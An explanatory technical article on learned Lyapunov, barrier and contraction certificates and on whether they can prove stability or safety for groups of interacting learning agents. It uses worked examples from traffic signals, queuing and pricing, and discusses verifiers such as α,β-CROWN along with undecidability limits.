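# Can learned stability certificates verify the joint dynamics of interacting learning agents?

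## What a stability or safety certificate proves

A stability or safety certificate is a mathematical function whose values prove that a changing system will settle down, or that it will never enter a forbidden region, in every possible future. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in his 1892 doctoral dissertation as a way to establish that a motion is stable without solving its equations. For most of the time since, researchers designed certificates by hand for each system. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the newer practice of training a neural network to serve as the certificate, often alongside the network that controls the system.

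In the textbook case, a certificate covers one machine with one fixed controller. A harder case is a group of agents that affect one another and keep learning, such as robots that share a warehouse, trading programs in one market, or AI models that train on each other's answers. Each agent that learns changes the surroundings of all the others, so a learned certificate that holds for their joint behaviour now may not hold after they update.

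Empirical testing alone cannot supply the guarantees that safety-critical control needs, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) points out. Suppose x changes at each step by the rule x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + x(t)³. From a start at 0.4, x shrinks towards 0. From a start at 0.45, it reaches about 0.55 after ten steps and nearly 69 after sixteen. A tester who tried only starts up to 0.44 would see only convergence, and one who stopped each run after ten steps would see a mild drift. Testing can cover only some of the starting points, and each run only for a limited time. The number of starting points to cover also grows rapidly with the number of agents. Ten robots on a floor, each with a position and a velocity, have forty coordinates between them, so a grid with ten values per coordinate contains 10⁴⁰ starting points.

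### States, policies and settling down

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that describes it fully enough to determine what happens next. A policy π is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. Once the policy is fixed, the system evolves without further input, following x(t+1) = g(x(t)) in discrete time or dx/dt = g(x) in continuous time, where g combines the physics with the policy. A trajectory is the path the state traces from a given start. An equilibrium x* is a state that the system never leaves once there, so g(x*) = x* in discrete time and g(x*) = 0 in continuous time.

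An equilibrium x* is stable if, for every positive distance ε, there is a positive distance δ such that every trajectory that starts within δ of x* stays within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, trajectories that start close enough to x* converge to it. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable but not asymptotically stable, because a small push leaves it swinging forever by a small amount.

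The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. For the cubic rule above, the region of attraction of the equilibrium at 0 is the set of states between −√0.2 and √0.2, roughly ±0.447. A forward-invariant set is a set of states that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves. The region of attraction is one example, but a forward-invariant set need not contain an attracting equilibrium. Nearly every certificate works by identifying a forward-invariant set.

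### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, rather like an energy. To prove asymptotic stability it has to meet three conditions on some region around the equilibrium:

- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- V falls along every trajectory away from x*. In discrete time this means V(g(x)) < V(x). In continuous time it means ∇V(x)·g(x) < 0, where the left-hand side is the rate at which V changes as the state moves.

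A simple example is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) with V(x) = x². After one step, V equals (0.8x)² = 0.64x², a fall of 36% whatever the value of x. After ten steps, V is about 1.2% of its original value. The calculation doesn't depend on where the system started or how long it has run, so it covers infinitely many trajectories at once.

The general proof starts with a sublevel set, the states with V(x) ≤ c for some level c, that is closed and bounded and lies where the three conditions hold. Each step lowers V, so a trajectory that starts in the set stays in it, which makes the set forward-invariant. V cannot go below zero, so along the trajectory it approaches some limit L. If L were positive, the trajectory would stay among states with V between L and c, all of them at least some fixed distance from the equilibrium. If g and V are continuous, the drop in V per step has a smallest value d > 0 on those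 states, so after more than c/d steps V would be negative, which is impossible. Therefore L = 0 and the state converges to x*. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the full proof and also shows that the state converges from every starting state if the conditions hold everywhere and V grows without bound as the state moves off to infinity.

The sublevel set matters because, even if V falls at every point of a chosen box, a discrete step can jump out of the box to a state nobody has checked. Li and colleagues therefore require that, at every state in the box, either V is at least some threshold ρ, or V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state is still in the box. The states in the box with V below ρ then form a forward-invariant set inside the region of attraction. For the cubic rule, V = x² becomes x²(0.8 + x²)² after one step, which is smaller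 exactly when 0 < x² < 0.2, so the certificate recovers the whole region of attraction. Usually a certificate yields only an inner part of the region, and how large a part depends on how well the shape of V matches the system.

A weaker condition, that V never rises, proves stability but not convergence. Convergence can sometimes still be proved with LaSalle's invariance principle, which Bof and colleagues state for discrete time. If the equilibrium is the only trajectory that can stay among the states where V is not falling, then bounded trajectories converge to it. For example, a pendulum with friction comes to rest even though its energy stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing, when its velocity is zero.

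### Barrier functions

Safety and stability are different requirements. A drone that circles forever without touching a building is safe but never settles, and a drone that would otherwise settle on its landing pad is unsafe if it crashes on the way. A barrier function h proves safety by separating the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In the sign convention of Dawson and colleagues (other authors reverse it), h must satisfy h(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state, h(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and dh/dt ≤ −γh along trajectories for some positive constant γ.

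The last inequality implies that h multiplied by e^(γt) never increases, so h at time t is at most e^(−γt) times its starting value. A trajectory that starts with h ≤ 0 therefore keeps h ≤ 0, and it never reaches an unsafe state because h > 0 in every unsafe state. The value of h may still rise while it is well below zero, so the system can approach the boundary as long as it slows down on the way. In discrete time the matching condition is h(g(x)) ≤ (1 − γ)h(x) with γ between 0 and 1, and the same conclusion follows step by step.

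Any Lyapunov function yields barrier functions, because its sublevel sets are forward-invariant. For example, suppose x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) starts with |x| ≤ 2, and states with |x| > 3 are unsafe. The Lyapunov function x² then gives the barrier function h(x) = x² − 4. But a barrier function doesn't always yield a Lyapunov function, as the circling drone shows.

Real systems are noisy, and unbounded noise will eventually push almost any state anywhere, so a certificate for a random system bounds a probability. It does this using a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value, given its history, is never above its present value. A stochastic barrier function B is nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 outside the safe set, and its value along the system's trajectory is a supermartingale for as long as the system remains safe. The probability of staying safe forever, starting from x(0),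 is then at least 1 − B(x(0)).

The bound follows from the conditions by Ville's inequality, which *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses for systems controlled by neural networks. Under this inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at b has probability at most b of ever reaching 1. For example, a gambler in a fair or losing game who starts with 10 pence and cannot go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding a pound, since otherwise the expected holding would exceed 10 pence. The safety argument treats the system as frozen once it leaves the safe set. B is at least 1 there, so Ville's inequality limits the probability that the system ever leaves.

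For example, suppose a positive number x is multiplied at each step by 0.5 or 1.2, with equal probability, and values of 10 or more are unsafe. With B(x) = x/10, the expected value of B falls by 15% a step, and a start at x = 1 gives a safety probability of at least 90%. But B(x) = (x/10)³ is also a supermartingale, since the average of 0.5³ and 1.2³ is about 0.93, and it gives at least 99.9% from the same start. The bound depends on the choice of B as well as on the system, so a weak bound may only reflect a poor choice of B.

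*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that the supermartingale requirement can make a suitable B hard to find. A common relaxation lets the expected value of B grow by up to β per step. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) states a form of this relaxation in which the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least 1 − (α + βH), where α is the largest value of B on the starting set. This bound weakens as H grows. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.0001, it is 98% after 100 steps and 89% after 1,000, and by 9,900 steps it has fallen to 0%, which guarantees nothing.

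### Contraction

A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially fast, meaning that the distance between them after time t is at most R·e^(−λt) times their initial distance, for some constants R ≥ 1 and λ > 0. The certificate is a metric, a way of measuring distance that can vary from place to place, under which the gap between neighbouring trajectories always shrinks. A contracting system need not have an equilibrium. For example, if x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t), where u is any outside signal, two copies that receive the same u close 20% of the gap between them at each step, wherever u drives them. Dawson and colleagues write that contraction is mainly used for following a moving target, and that bounded disturbances then cause only bounded errors.

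### Existence, fit and proof

People who work with learned certificates make three kinds of claim that sound alike. The first is that a certificate exists, meaning that some function satisfies the inequalities, whether or not anybody can write it down. The second is that a particular candidate satisfies the inequalities at the states where it was tested. The third, which is the one that matters for safety, is that the candidate has been proved to satisfy them at every state in a stated region.

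The cubic rule shows that a candidate can pass at every tested point and still fail elsewhere in the region. Suppose the candidate is V = x² and the region is the interval from −0.45 to 0.45. V falls at all eight nonzero multiples of 0.1 in that interval, but it rises where |x| is between about 0.4472 and 0.45. These bad states make up about 0.6% of the interval, so a few hundred random samples would probably hit one, but nothing ensures that the bad states of a forty-dimensional system make up as large a share. A proof is easy on the smaller interval from −0.44 to 0.44, where the multiplier 0.8 + x² is at most 0.9936, so V falls by more than 1% a step at every nonzero state.

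Nobody can do this algebra by hand for a neural network, so it is done by a verifier, a program that reasons about whole regions of states. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if it runs out of time. An "unknown" result neither proves nor refutes the candidate. A "verified" result applies only to g. If the equations misdescribe the robot, or if the policy inside g changes, someone has to check the inequalities again.

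### When no certificate turns up

A system can be stable even when a candidate Lyapunov function fails. For example, the system x → 0.5x + 2y, y → 0.5y is stable because y halves at every step, and x also shrinks toward zero once y is small. But from the point (0, 1), the squared distance from the origin, x² + y², rises from 1 to 4.25 in the first step, so it is not a Lyapunov function. The function x² + 8y² is a Lyapunov function for this system. From the same point, its values are 8, 6, 4.5 and 2.375, and they keep falling toward zero.

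A system can be stable even if an entire family of candidate functions fails to certify it. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024) note in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* that their stability test for systems containing ReLU units, the most common building block of neural networks, is inconclusive when it finds no solution. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026) give a stronger example in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. In polar coordinates their system is dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r². The state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others, and ends each turn closer to the origin. The Lyapunov function r²·e^(−5 sin 2θ) proves that every trajectory converges to the origin. But no polynomial of any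 degree is a Lyapunov function for this system, so a search through polynomials could run for ever even though the system is stable.

Proving that an equilibrium is unstable requires a separate argument. Bof and colleagues give a condition that mirrors Lyapunov's. An equilibrium is unstable if there is a function that is zero there, positive at some states arbitrarily close to it, and increasing at each step wherever it is positive nearby. For x(t+1) = 1.2x(t), the function V = x² meets this condition because it grows by 44% at each step.

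Under mild conditions, the converse Lyapunov theorems guarantee that a stable system has a certificate. Mathematicians, chiefly José Luis Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil, had settled most of the question of whether stability implies a certificate by the end of the 1950s (Kellett, 2015, *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*). If a system's equations are continuous and do not change with time, asymptotic stability implies that a smooth Lyapunov function exists. The guarantee is weaker for plain stability, because the Lyapunov function may have to depend on time even when the equations do not.

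The proofs are little help in finding the function. They typically define V(x) by following the trajectory from x and adding up some measure of its distance from the equilibrium over all future time. For x(t+1) = 0.8x(t), using squared distance, the sum is x² + 0.64x² + 0.64²x² + … = x²/0.36, a multiple of the V used above. This sum is easy to compute because the trajectory has a simple formula, but someone who has a formula for every trajectory hardly needs a certificate. Kellett compares the theorems to Shannon's result that good codes for a noisy channel exist, which gave engineers a target but no actual code. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) make the same criticism in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, except for the simplest classes of system, such as linear ones, where V can be found by solving a matrix equation.

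Beyond those classes, there are limits on what any search can do. In *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) consider systems whose equations are polynomials with all terms of the same degree. They prove that, for every odd degree from three upwards and with enough variables, no algorithm can always decide whether all trajectories converge stably to the origin. Stable systems of this kind always have a certificate of a certain algebraic form, so a program that tries ever higher degrees will eventually find one. If the system is not stable, that program never stops, and no other program can confirm instability in every such case. A few weeks earlier, in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, Korda (2026) had shown that stability without the requirement of convergence is also undecidable,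 with a proof he credits entirely to ChatGPT and Claude.

Systems controlled by neural networks are no easier to verify. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that global asymptotic stability is undecidable even for a linear system controlled by a ReLU network. For safety, *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that no algorithm can always decide whether such a system ever enters a given set of states, even when the system has a single starting state and the network has one hidden layer. A proof may still be possible for a particular system, but any verifier for learned controllers, however good, will have to return "unknown" or run forever on some systems.

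## Which joint dynamics a certificate can be about

A certificate proves something about one rule of change, but people use "joint dynamics" for at least three different rules in a group of learning agents. Here x is the state of the world and θ is the list of all the agents' policy parameters, such as their neural network weights.

- The execution dynamics describe how the world changes while every agent keeps its policy: x(t+1) = f(x(t), θ), where θ never changes.
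- The learning dynamics describe how the policies change as the agents train on one another's behaviour: θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γF(θ(t)). F gives the direction in which the learning rules move the parameters, and γ sets the size of the step.
- The coupled dynamics describe both at once: x(t+1) = f(x(t), θ(t)) and θ(t+1) = θ(t) + γG(θ(t), x(t)).

A proof about one of these systems may prove nothing about the other two. Traffic lights are a good test case because researchers have results on all three.

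### Execution dynamics

For traffic lights, the state x is the number of cars waiting to make each movement through each junction. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely studied policy in which each junction gives green to the movements with the highest pressure. Pressure is roughly the difference between the number of cars waiting to make a movement and the number already queuing on the road ahead, multiplied by the rate at which cars can leave. If 12 cars are waiting to enter a road where 5 are already queuing, and 9 are waiting to enter an empty road, the 9 go first, assuming both groups can leave at the same rate.

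Cars arrive at random, so the queues never settle at a fixed length. Stability here means that the long-run average of the expected total queue is finite. The Lyapunov function V is the sum of the squared queue lengths. Under max-pressure control, its expected change in one step is at most k − ε√V, for some positive constants k and ε. V may rise while the queues are short, but it tends to fall once √V exceeds k/ε. Because V cannot go below zero, adding up the changes over a long run shows that the long-run average of √V is at most k/ε.

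This proof covers every level of demand that some schedule of lights could serve with capacity to spare. It relies on a queue model in which the turning proportions are known and every road has unlimited room. Real roads fill up, and safety would mean, for example, that no queue ever backs up into the junction behind it. A model with unlimited room cannot represent that condition. Al Asif and colleagues note that researchers usually test stability in detailed simulations of only a few demand patterns.

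### Learning dynamics

In *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023) study traffic lights that learn. Each of the four junctions is 200 metres from its two nearest neighbours and divides a 60-second cycle between two directions of traffic. The state is now four numbers, the seconds of green that each junction gives to its first direction. Each junction uses two-hour simulations to estimate how a slightly different split would change the waiting time on its own approaches, and adjusts its split accordingly.

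Stability in this system means that the splits settle down, and safety means that they never leave a permitted range. Czechowski and Oliehoek chose a range of 20 to 40 seconds, so a proof of safety would establish that every direction always gets at least 20 seconds of green, however long the lights train. But the waiting times come from a simulator and have no formula, so nobody could write F down. They sampled 125 points on each face of the permitted region and found that learning would move the splits inwards from all of them, which is good evidence of safety but not a proof. On a real road, some of the learners might also belong to other people, who need not disclose their learning rules.

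Even a full proof would not bound the queues. The busiest lanes in the simulation receive a car every five seconds, or 12 per cycle. Suppose a lane releases one car for every two seconds of green. With 22 seconds of green, it releases 11 cars per cycle, so its queue grows by 60 cars an hour even though the split stays inside the permitted range. A queue can also stay bounded when the learning never settles. If learning keeps the split moving back and forth between 25 and 35 seconds, the lane can always release more cars than arrive.

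### Coupled dynamics

In the coupled dynamics, a jam that builds up under a poor policy is still there when the policy improves. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020) explain in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems* that this matters within a single morning, when a delayed car stays on the road and delays others. It doesn't matter for drivers who adjust their route once a day, because Monday's rush-hour jam clears before Tuesday.

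The state is the pair (x, θ). Stability can mean that the world and the policies both settle, or only that the world stays within bounds while the policies keep changing. Safety means that the world avoids forbidden states throughout training, even under the bad policies that agents try. A proof would hold without the agents being frozen, which makes it the most useful of the three for agents that learn while deployed. It is also the hardest to obtain, since it seems to require equations for the world and every learner.

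Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write these equations out for two agents. Each agent updates its parameters using the states it has seen and its own actions, but those states also depend on the other agent's changing policy, an effect called non-stationarity. They measure stability in training runs, for example by estimating whether nearby parameter settings drift apart, but offer no formal guarantees. Four of their five test environments are one-shot games with no world state, so the coupled dynamics there reduce to learning dynamics.

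Proofs about coupled dynamics do exist, and some of them avoid the learners' equations altogether. Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, study routers that compete to send packets of data to servers. At each step, router i receives a packet with probability λᵢ, and server j finishes the packet it holds, if any, with probability μⱼ. A server can hold one packet at a time, and rejected packets go back to their router's queue. The proof assumes only that each router's learning has "no regret", meaning that over long periods it does almost as well per step as the best single server would have done in hindsight. If this holds with high probability, and no λᵢ exceeds λ_max, the expected total queue stays bounded whenever

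Σλᵢ < (1 − λ_max) Σμⱼ.

For ten routers with λ = 0.1 each, a central scheduler needs a total service rate above 1, while the learners need a rate above about 1.11. For two routers with λ = 0.5 each, the learners need a rate above 2. No weaker condition based only on these totals and λ_max would be enough in every case. The routers' choices do not have to converge.

Learners can also be in equilibrium while the system they act on is unstable. Gaitonde and Tardos consider routers that send packets to servers, which hold no packets and choose at random among those that arrive. They construct systems with ample capacity in which the routers are at a Nash equilibrium at every step, so none could do better by switching servers, but the queues are unstable. The routers with little traffic crowd the fast servers and leave the busy routers without enough service. If servers instead give priority to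 the oldest packet, no-regret learning keeps the queues bounded, provided that a central scheduler could handle twice the traffic.

Convergence is harder to guarantee than boundedness. *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (2026) proves that agents' learning converges when their actions affect the environment weakly enough, but does not show what happens as their influence grows.

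*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) obtains a stability guarantee for traffic lights by restricting what they can learn. Each junction always follows a max-pressure rule, and reinforcement learning sets only the mix between a pressure based on queues and one based on travel times. The average queue stays bounded however the mix varies over time and between junctions, as long as demand leaves some spare capacity. Roads inside the network hold a limited number of cars, so only the queues waiting to enter it can grow without limit, and these count in the same way in every mix. The learner can therefore change the drift of the Lyapunov function only by a bounded amount, so the function still falls when the entry queues are long. A badly trained mix could still cause long delays. In experiments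 on a 45-junction network, the trained mix cut the average delay by about 7% compared with the best fixed mix.

### Two agents, worked in full

A system of two agents is small enough to solve completely. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which two pricing programs' prices exceed their normal levels, and suppose that

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + k₁x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + k₂x₁.

The policy parameters k₁ and k₂ are positive numbers that set how strongly each program follows the other. While they stay fixed, these equations are the execution dynamics. Each program's price returns to normal if the other price stays at its normal level, and the Lyapunov functions V₁ = x₁²/2 and V₂ = x₂²/2 prove this.

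The joint system of the two programs is asymptotically stable exactly when k₁k₂ < 1. To show this, let r = √(k₁k₂), p = √k₂·x₁ + √k₁·x₂ and q = √k₂·x₁ − √k₁·x₂. Substituting the equations gives dp/dt = −(1 − r)p and dq/dt = −(1 + r)q. So q always shrinks, and p shrinks exactly when r < 1, which is equivalent to k₁k₂ < 1.

The obvious candidate for a joint certificate is the sum of the separate ones, V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2. Its rate of change is

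dV/dt = −x₁² − x₂² + (k₁ + k₂)x₁x₂.

The product x₁x₂ is at most (x₁² + x₂²)/2, with equality when x₁ = x₂. So V falls at every state except the origin exactly when k₁ + k₂ < 2. This is stricter than k₁k₂ < 1, as three cases show.

| k₁, k₂ | k₁k₂ | k₁ + k₂ | Joint system | Does V certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.60 | stable | yes |
| 0.8, 1.22 | 0.976 | 2.02 | stable | no |
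| 0.8, 1.3 | 1.04 | 2.10 | unstable | no |

With (0.8, 0.8), p halves about every 3.5 units of time. With (0.8, 1.22), p still shrinks but takes about 57 units to halve, and V rises at first if both prices start equally far above normal. A different function, W = k₂x₁² + k₁x₂², certifies this pair. W equals (p² + q²)/2, which falls whenever p and q both shrink, so W works for every stable pair of policies. With (0.8, 1.3), p doubles about every 35 units, and no Lyapunov function exists.

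Separate certificates for each agent do not certify the joint system. V₁ and V₂ are valid in all three cases and contain neither k₁ nor k₂, so inspecting them cannot distinguish the stable pairs from the unstable one. Joint stability depends on the strength of the loop between the agents. The condition k₁k₂ < 1 is a simple example of a small-gain condition, which bounds how strongly subsystems affect each other.

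A certificate also holds only for a particular set of policies. W contains both agents' parameters, so it has to change when either agent learns. If the second program raises k₂ from 1.22 to 1.3, the joint system becomes unstable even though the first program hasn't changed. If both programs' learning rules then settle at (0.8, 1.3), the learning dynamics are stable but the prices diverge. Even if each pair of policies has its own certificate, those certificates don't by themselves show that the system remains stable when the agents switch back and forth between pairs.

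The same gap between individual and joint stability appears in lines of vehicles. In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025), Zhou, Wu and colleagues point out that a disturbance can grow as it passes down the line even when each vehicle can recover from small disturbances on its own. If each driver's change of speed is 5% larger than that of the car ahead, a wobble of 1 km/h becomes one of about 11 km/h fifty cars back. Good individual performance doesn't guarantee good joint performance either. In *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (2008), a network performed better when some junctions followed a stabilising rule than when every junction minimised travel times locally.

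### What published multi-agent certificates cover

Most published multi-agent certificates concern execution dynamics, in which policies no longer change. Dawson and colleagues' survey defines certificates for a system whose controller is already given. The same is true of the certificates that Zhou and colleagues construct for lines of vehicles, drone formations and small power grids. The conditions for Zhou and colleagues' certificates bound each agent's Lyapunov function at the next step using the current values of its own and its neighbours' functions and any outside disturbance. They have no term for a change of policy.

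In *Lyapunov-Based Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Multi-agent Control*, Zhang, Dong and Pan (2020) define stability "at a fixed policy", even though they add a Lyapunov condition to the training of several agents. They give a test for whether a new policy inherits the stability of an old one, but the test has to hold at every state, and they acknowledge that nobody can visit infinitely many states to check it.

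Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, train controllers and certificates together for teams of robots and lines of vehicles. The state combines the states of all the agents, such as the robots' positions and orientations. The aim is for every agent to converge to a point inside its goal region without entering a forbidden one. They fit neural networks to the equations of motion and tighten the certificate's inequalities to allow for the error in the fit. A verifier then searches for states that violate these inequalities, and training resumes on any it finds. Training ends when the verifier finds none, and the resulting proof applies to the final controllers.

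## How a certificate is learned and how it is verified

Learning a certificate usually takes two programs. A learner adjusts a neural network until it satisfies the certificate's inequalities at a set of sampled states. A verifier then tries to prove that the inequalities hold at every state in a region.

### The training loss

Consider the Lyapunov condition in discrete time with a fixed rate of decay, V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ lies between 0 and 1. The learner measures how badly a candidate V violates this condition with the loss

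L = (1/N) Σ max(0, V(g(xᵢ)) − (1 − κ)V(xᵢ)),

where x₁, …, x_N are the sampled states. A state where the condition holds adds nothing to the loss, and any other state adds the size of its violation. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers L. If the learner is also training the policy inside g, the policy's weights change at the same time. For a barrier function, the loss has one term for each condition. It penalises positive values at starting states, negative values at unsafe states, and violations of the condition on how h changes.

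The function V = 0 has zero loss but does not prove stability, so designers usually choose a form that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, whatever the neural network φ computes. One such form is V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖² with β > 0. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) use a version of it in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*. When they train a policy and a certificate together, they also penalise values of V above ρ at states they want inside the certified set V(x) ≤ ρ. Otherwise, training could succeed with a certificate that covers only a tiny region.

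### Learning from counterexamples

A loss of zero shows only that the candidate fits the samples. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) puts the learner and a verifier in a loop, as Zhou, Wu and Yang did for their teams of robots. When the verifier finds a violation, the loop adds it to the samples and resumes training. This repeats until the verifier proves that no violations remain.

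The loop is older than neural certificates. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work from 2015 that combined fixed templates, such as polynomials with adjustable coefficients, with automated solvers. Chang, Roohi and Gao applied it to neural networks in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), training a controller and a Lyapunov function together and using a solver to find counterexamples. Much of the later work on neural certificates follows this pattern.

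The loop is not guaranteed to end, because training on one counterexample can create another somewhere else. In some cases no candidate can succeed. For example, the cubic rule x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + x(t)³ has an equilibrium at √0.2 ≈ 0.4472, so no V can decrease there. A learner that has to certify the interval from −0.45 to 0.45 will receive counterexamples forever, and the remedy is to certify a smaller region.

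CEGIS can take many rounds even on solvable problems. In experiments in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026), the CEGIS tool FOSSIL averaged about 17 rounds on a linear system with eight state variables and succeeded in eight of ten runs.

### The condition on a box

Many verifiers accept only boxes, regions that give each coordinate a fixed range. The sets that trajectories stay inside are usually sublevel sets of V, which can have almost any shape. The condition from Li and colleagues described earlier gets round this mismatch. In symbols, every x in the box B must satisfy

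V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

The cubic rule can be checked with V = x², κ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.19 on the interval B from −0.45 to 0.45. V rises where |x| is above 0.4472, so a requirement that V fall everywhere in B would fail. But V is above 0.19 at those states, so they satisfy the first alternative. Where V is below 0.19, it falls by nearly 2% or more at each step and the next state stays in B. The condition therefore holds throughout B and certifies every state with |x| below about 0.436.

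The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, first searches for a violation by taking many states in the box and moving each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. If it finds none, one could still exist, so the verifier then tries to compute a guaranteed bound on the worst violation in the box. If the bound is too loose to rule out a violation, the verifier splits the box into smaller pieces and tries again on each, a strategy known as branch and bound.

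### A worked example with one ReLU

Let g(x) = 0.5x + 0.3·ReLU(x) on the box from −1 to 1, with V(x) = |x|. ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has a kink at 0.

The verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If the input ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins the points (ℓ, 0) and (u, u). The lower line is αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. On this box the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5, and α = 0 gives a lower line of 0. Substituting both into g gives

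0.5x ≤ g(x) ≤ 0.65x + 0.15.

These bounds prove that g(x) always lies between −0.5 and 0.8, so the state stays in the box, but they do not prove that V falls. At x = 0.2, they allow a next state as large as 0.28, although the true value is 0.16. For x between about −0.09 and 0.43, they do not rule out that V rises or stays level, so the result on the whole interval is inconclusive.

Splitting the box at 0 is enough to prove that V decreases. On the piece from 0 to 1, the ReLU equals x exactly, so g(x) = 0.8x and V(g(x)) = 0.8V(x). On the piece from −1 to 0, the ReLU is 0, so g(x) = 0.5x and V(g(x)) = 0.5V(x). V therefore falls by at least 20% a step at every nonzero state in the box, so every trajectory that starts there converges to 0.

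The same method works for larger networks, with lines for every unit. The verifier works backwards from the output through the layers, substituting one set of lines into the next, until it has a single linear bound in terms of the state. This takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

### Why verifiers skip the states near the equilibrium

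The split worked because it fell exactly on the kink. Suppose instead that the box runs from −1 to 2 and the verifier always cuts an unsettled piece in half. No cut ever lands on 0, so one piece always runs from some −a to some b with 0 inside it. On that piece, the upper bound on g at x = 0 is 0.3ab/(a + b), which is positive, while V(0) = 0, so the verifier can never settle the piece, however small it becomes. If the verifier may skip all states within 0.01 of the equilibrium, it finishes after at most eight successive cuts.

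α,β-CROWN can also split according to whether a unit is on or off, which deals with this kink directly. But the difficulty is more general. Both V and the amount by which it falls shrink to zero at the equilibrium, so any fixed error in the calculation eventually exceeds them. For x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) with V = x², the fall in V at x = 0.001 is only 0.00000036. A solver with a tolerance of 0.001 cannot distinguish that from no fall at all.

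A certificate that excludes a region around the equilibrium can show, under suitable conditions at the region's boundary, that trajectories enter a small set and stay there, but not that they converge to a point. For many smooth systems, a separate argument based on a linear approximation near the equilibrium can prove convergence. In other cases, trajectories do not converge to a point. Long and colleagues exclude a small ball because policies trained by reinforcement learning often settle near the target rather than on it.

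### How the verifiers differ

Besides linear bounds, researchers use three older families of verifier. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers decide whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic. Mixed-integer programming optimises over variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Here, a variable set to 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU is off or on. Sum-of-squares programming searches for a way to write a polynomial as a sum of squared polynomials, which would prove that it is never negative.

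| Method | What it handles | What counts as a proof | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT | logic and arithmetic, in some solvers also functions such as cosine | no state satisfies the formula "the condition fails here" | slow with many variables or strong nonlinearity |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU networks and other piecewise-linear functions | the largest possible violation is zero | the number of on/off patterns can double with each unit |
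| Sums of squares | polynomials | a sum of squares equal to the required expression | grows quickly with dimension and degree; rounding errors |
| Linear bounds with branch and bound | most networks and common nonlinear functions | the bound has the right sign on every piece | the number of pieces can grow exponentially with dimension |

Some of these methods solve a slightly easier problem than checking the original condition. The SMT solver dReal, for example, can return "δ-sat", which means that a loosened version of the formula has a solution. This result neither proves nor refutes the original condition. Other tools leave out the states near the equilibrium or replace a cosine with a polynomial approximation.

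Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, measured how much these shortcuts matter. They ran five earlier tools on the systems each could handle, 51 in all. The tools certified 19 systems under their own conditions, and 11 of those certificates passed when Cao and colleagues rechecked them without any relaxation. Of the other eight, four had only a δ-sat result and four failed a stricter sum-of-squares check. Those eight may still be valid certificates, but nobody has proved it.

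Better software is unlikely to make verification fast for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given linear property is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, any verifier that is always correct must take more than polynomial time on some networks. The problem is hard because each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰. This is a milder obstacle than the undecidability results for whole trajectories, since a program could in principle check every pattern. Branch and bound skips most patterns when the bounds are tight, which is why verifiable networks tend to be small and trained to be easy to verify.

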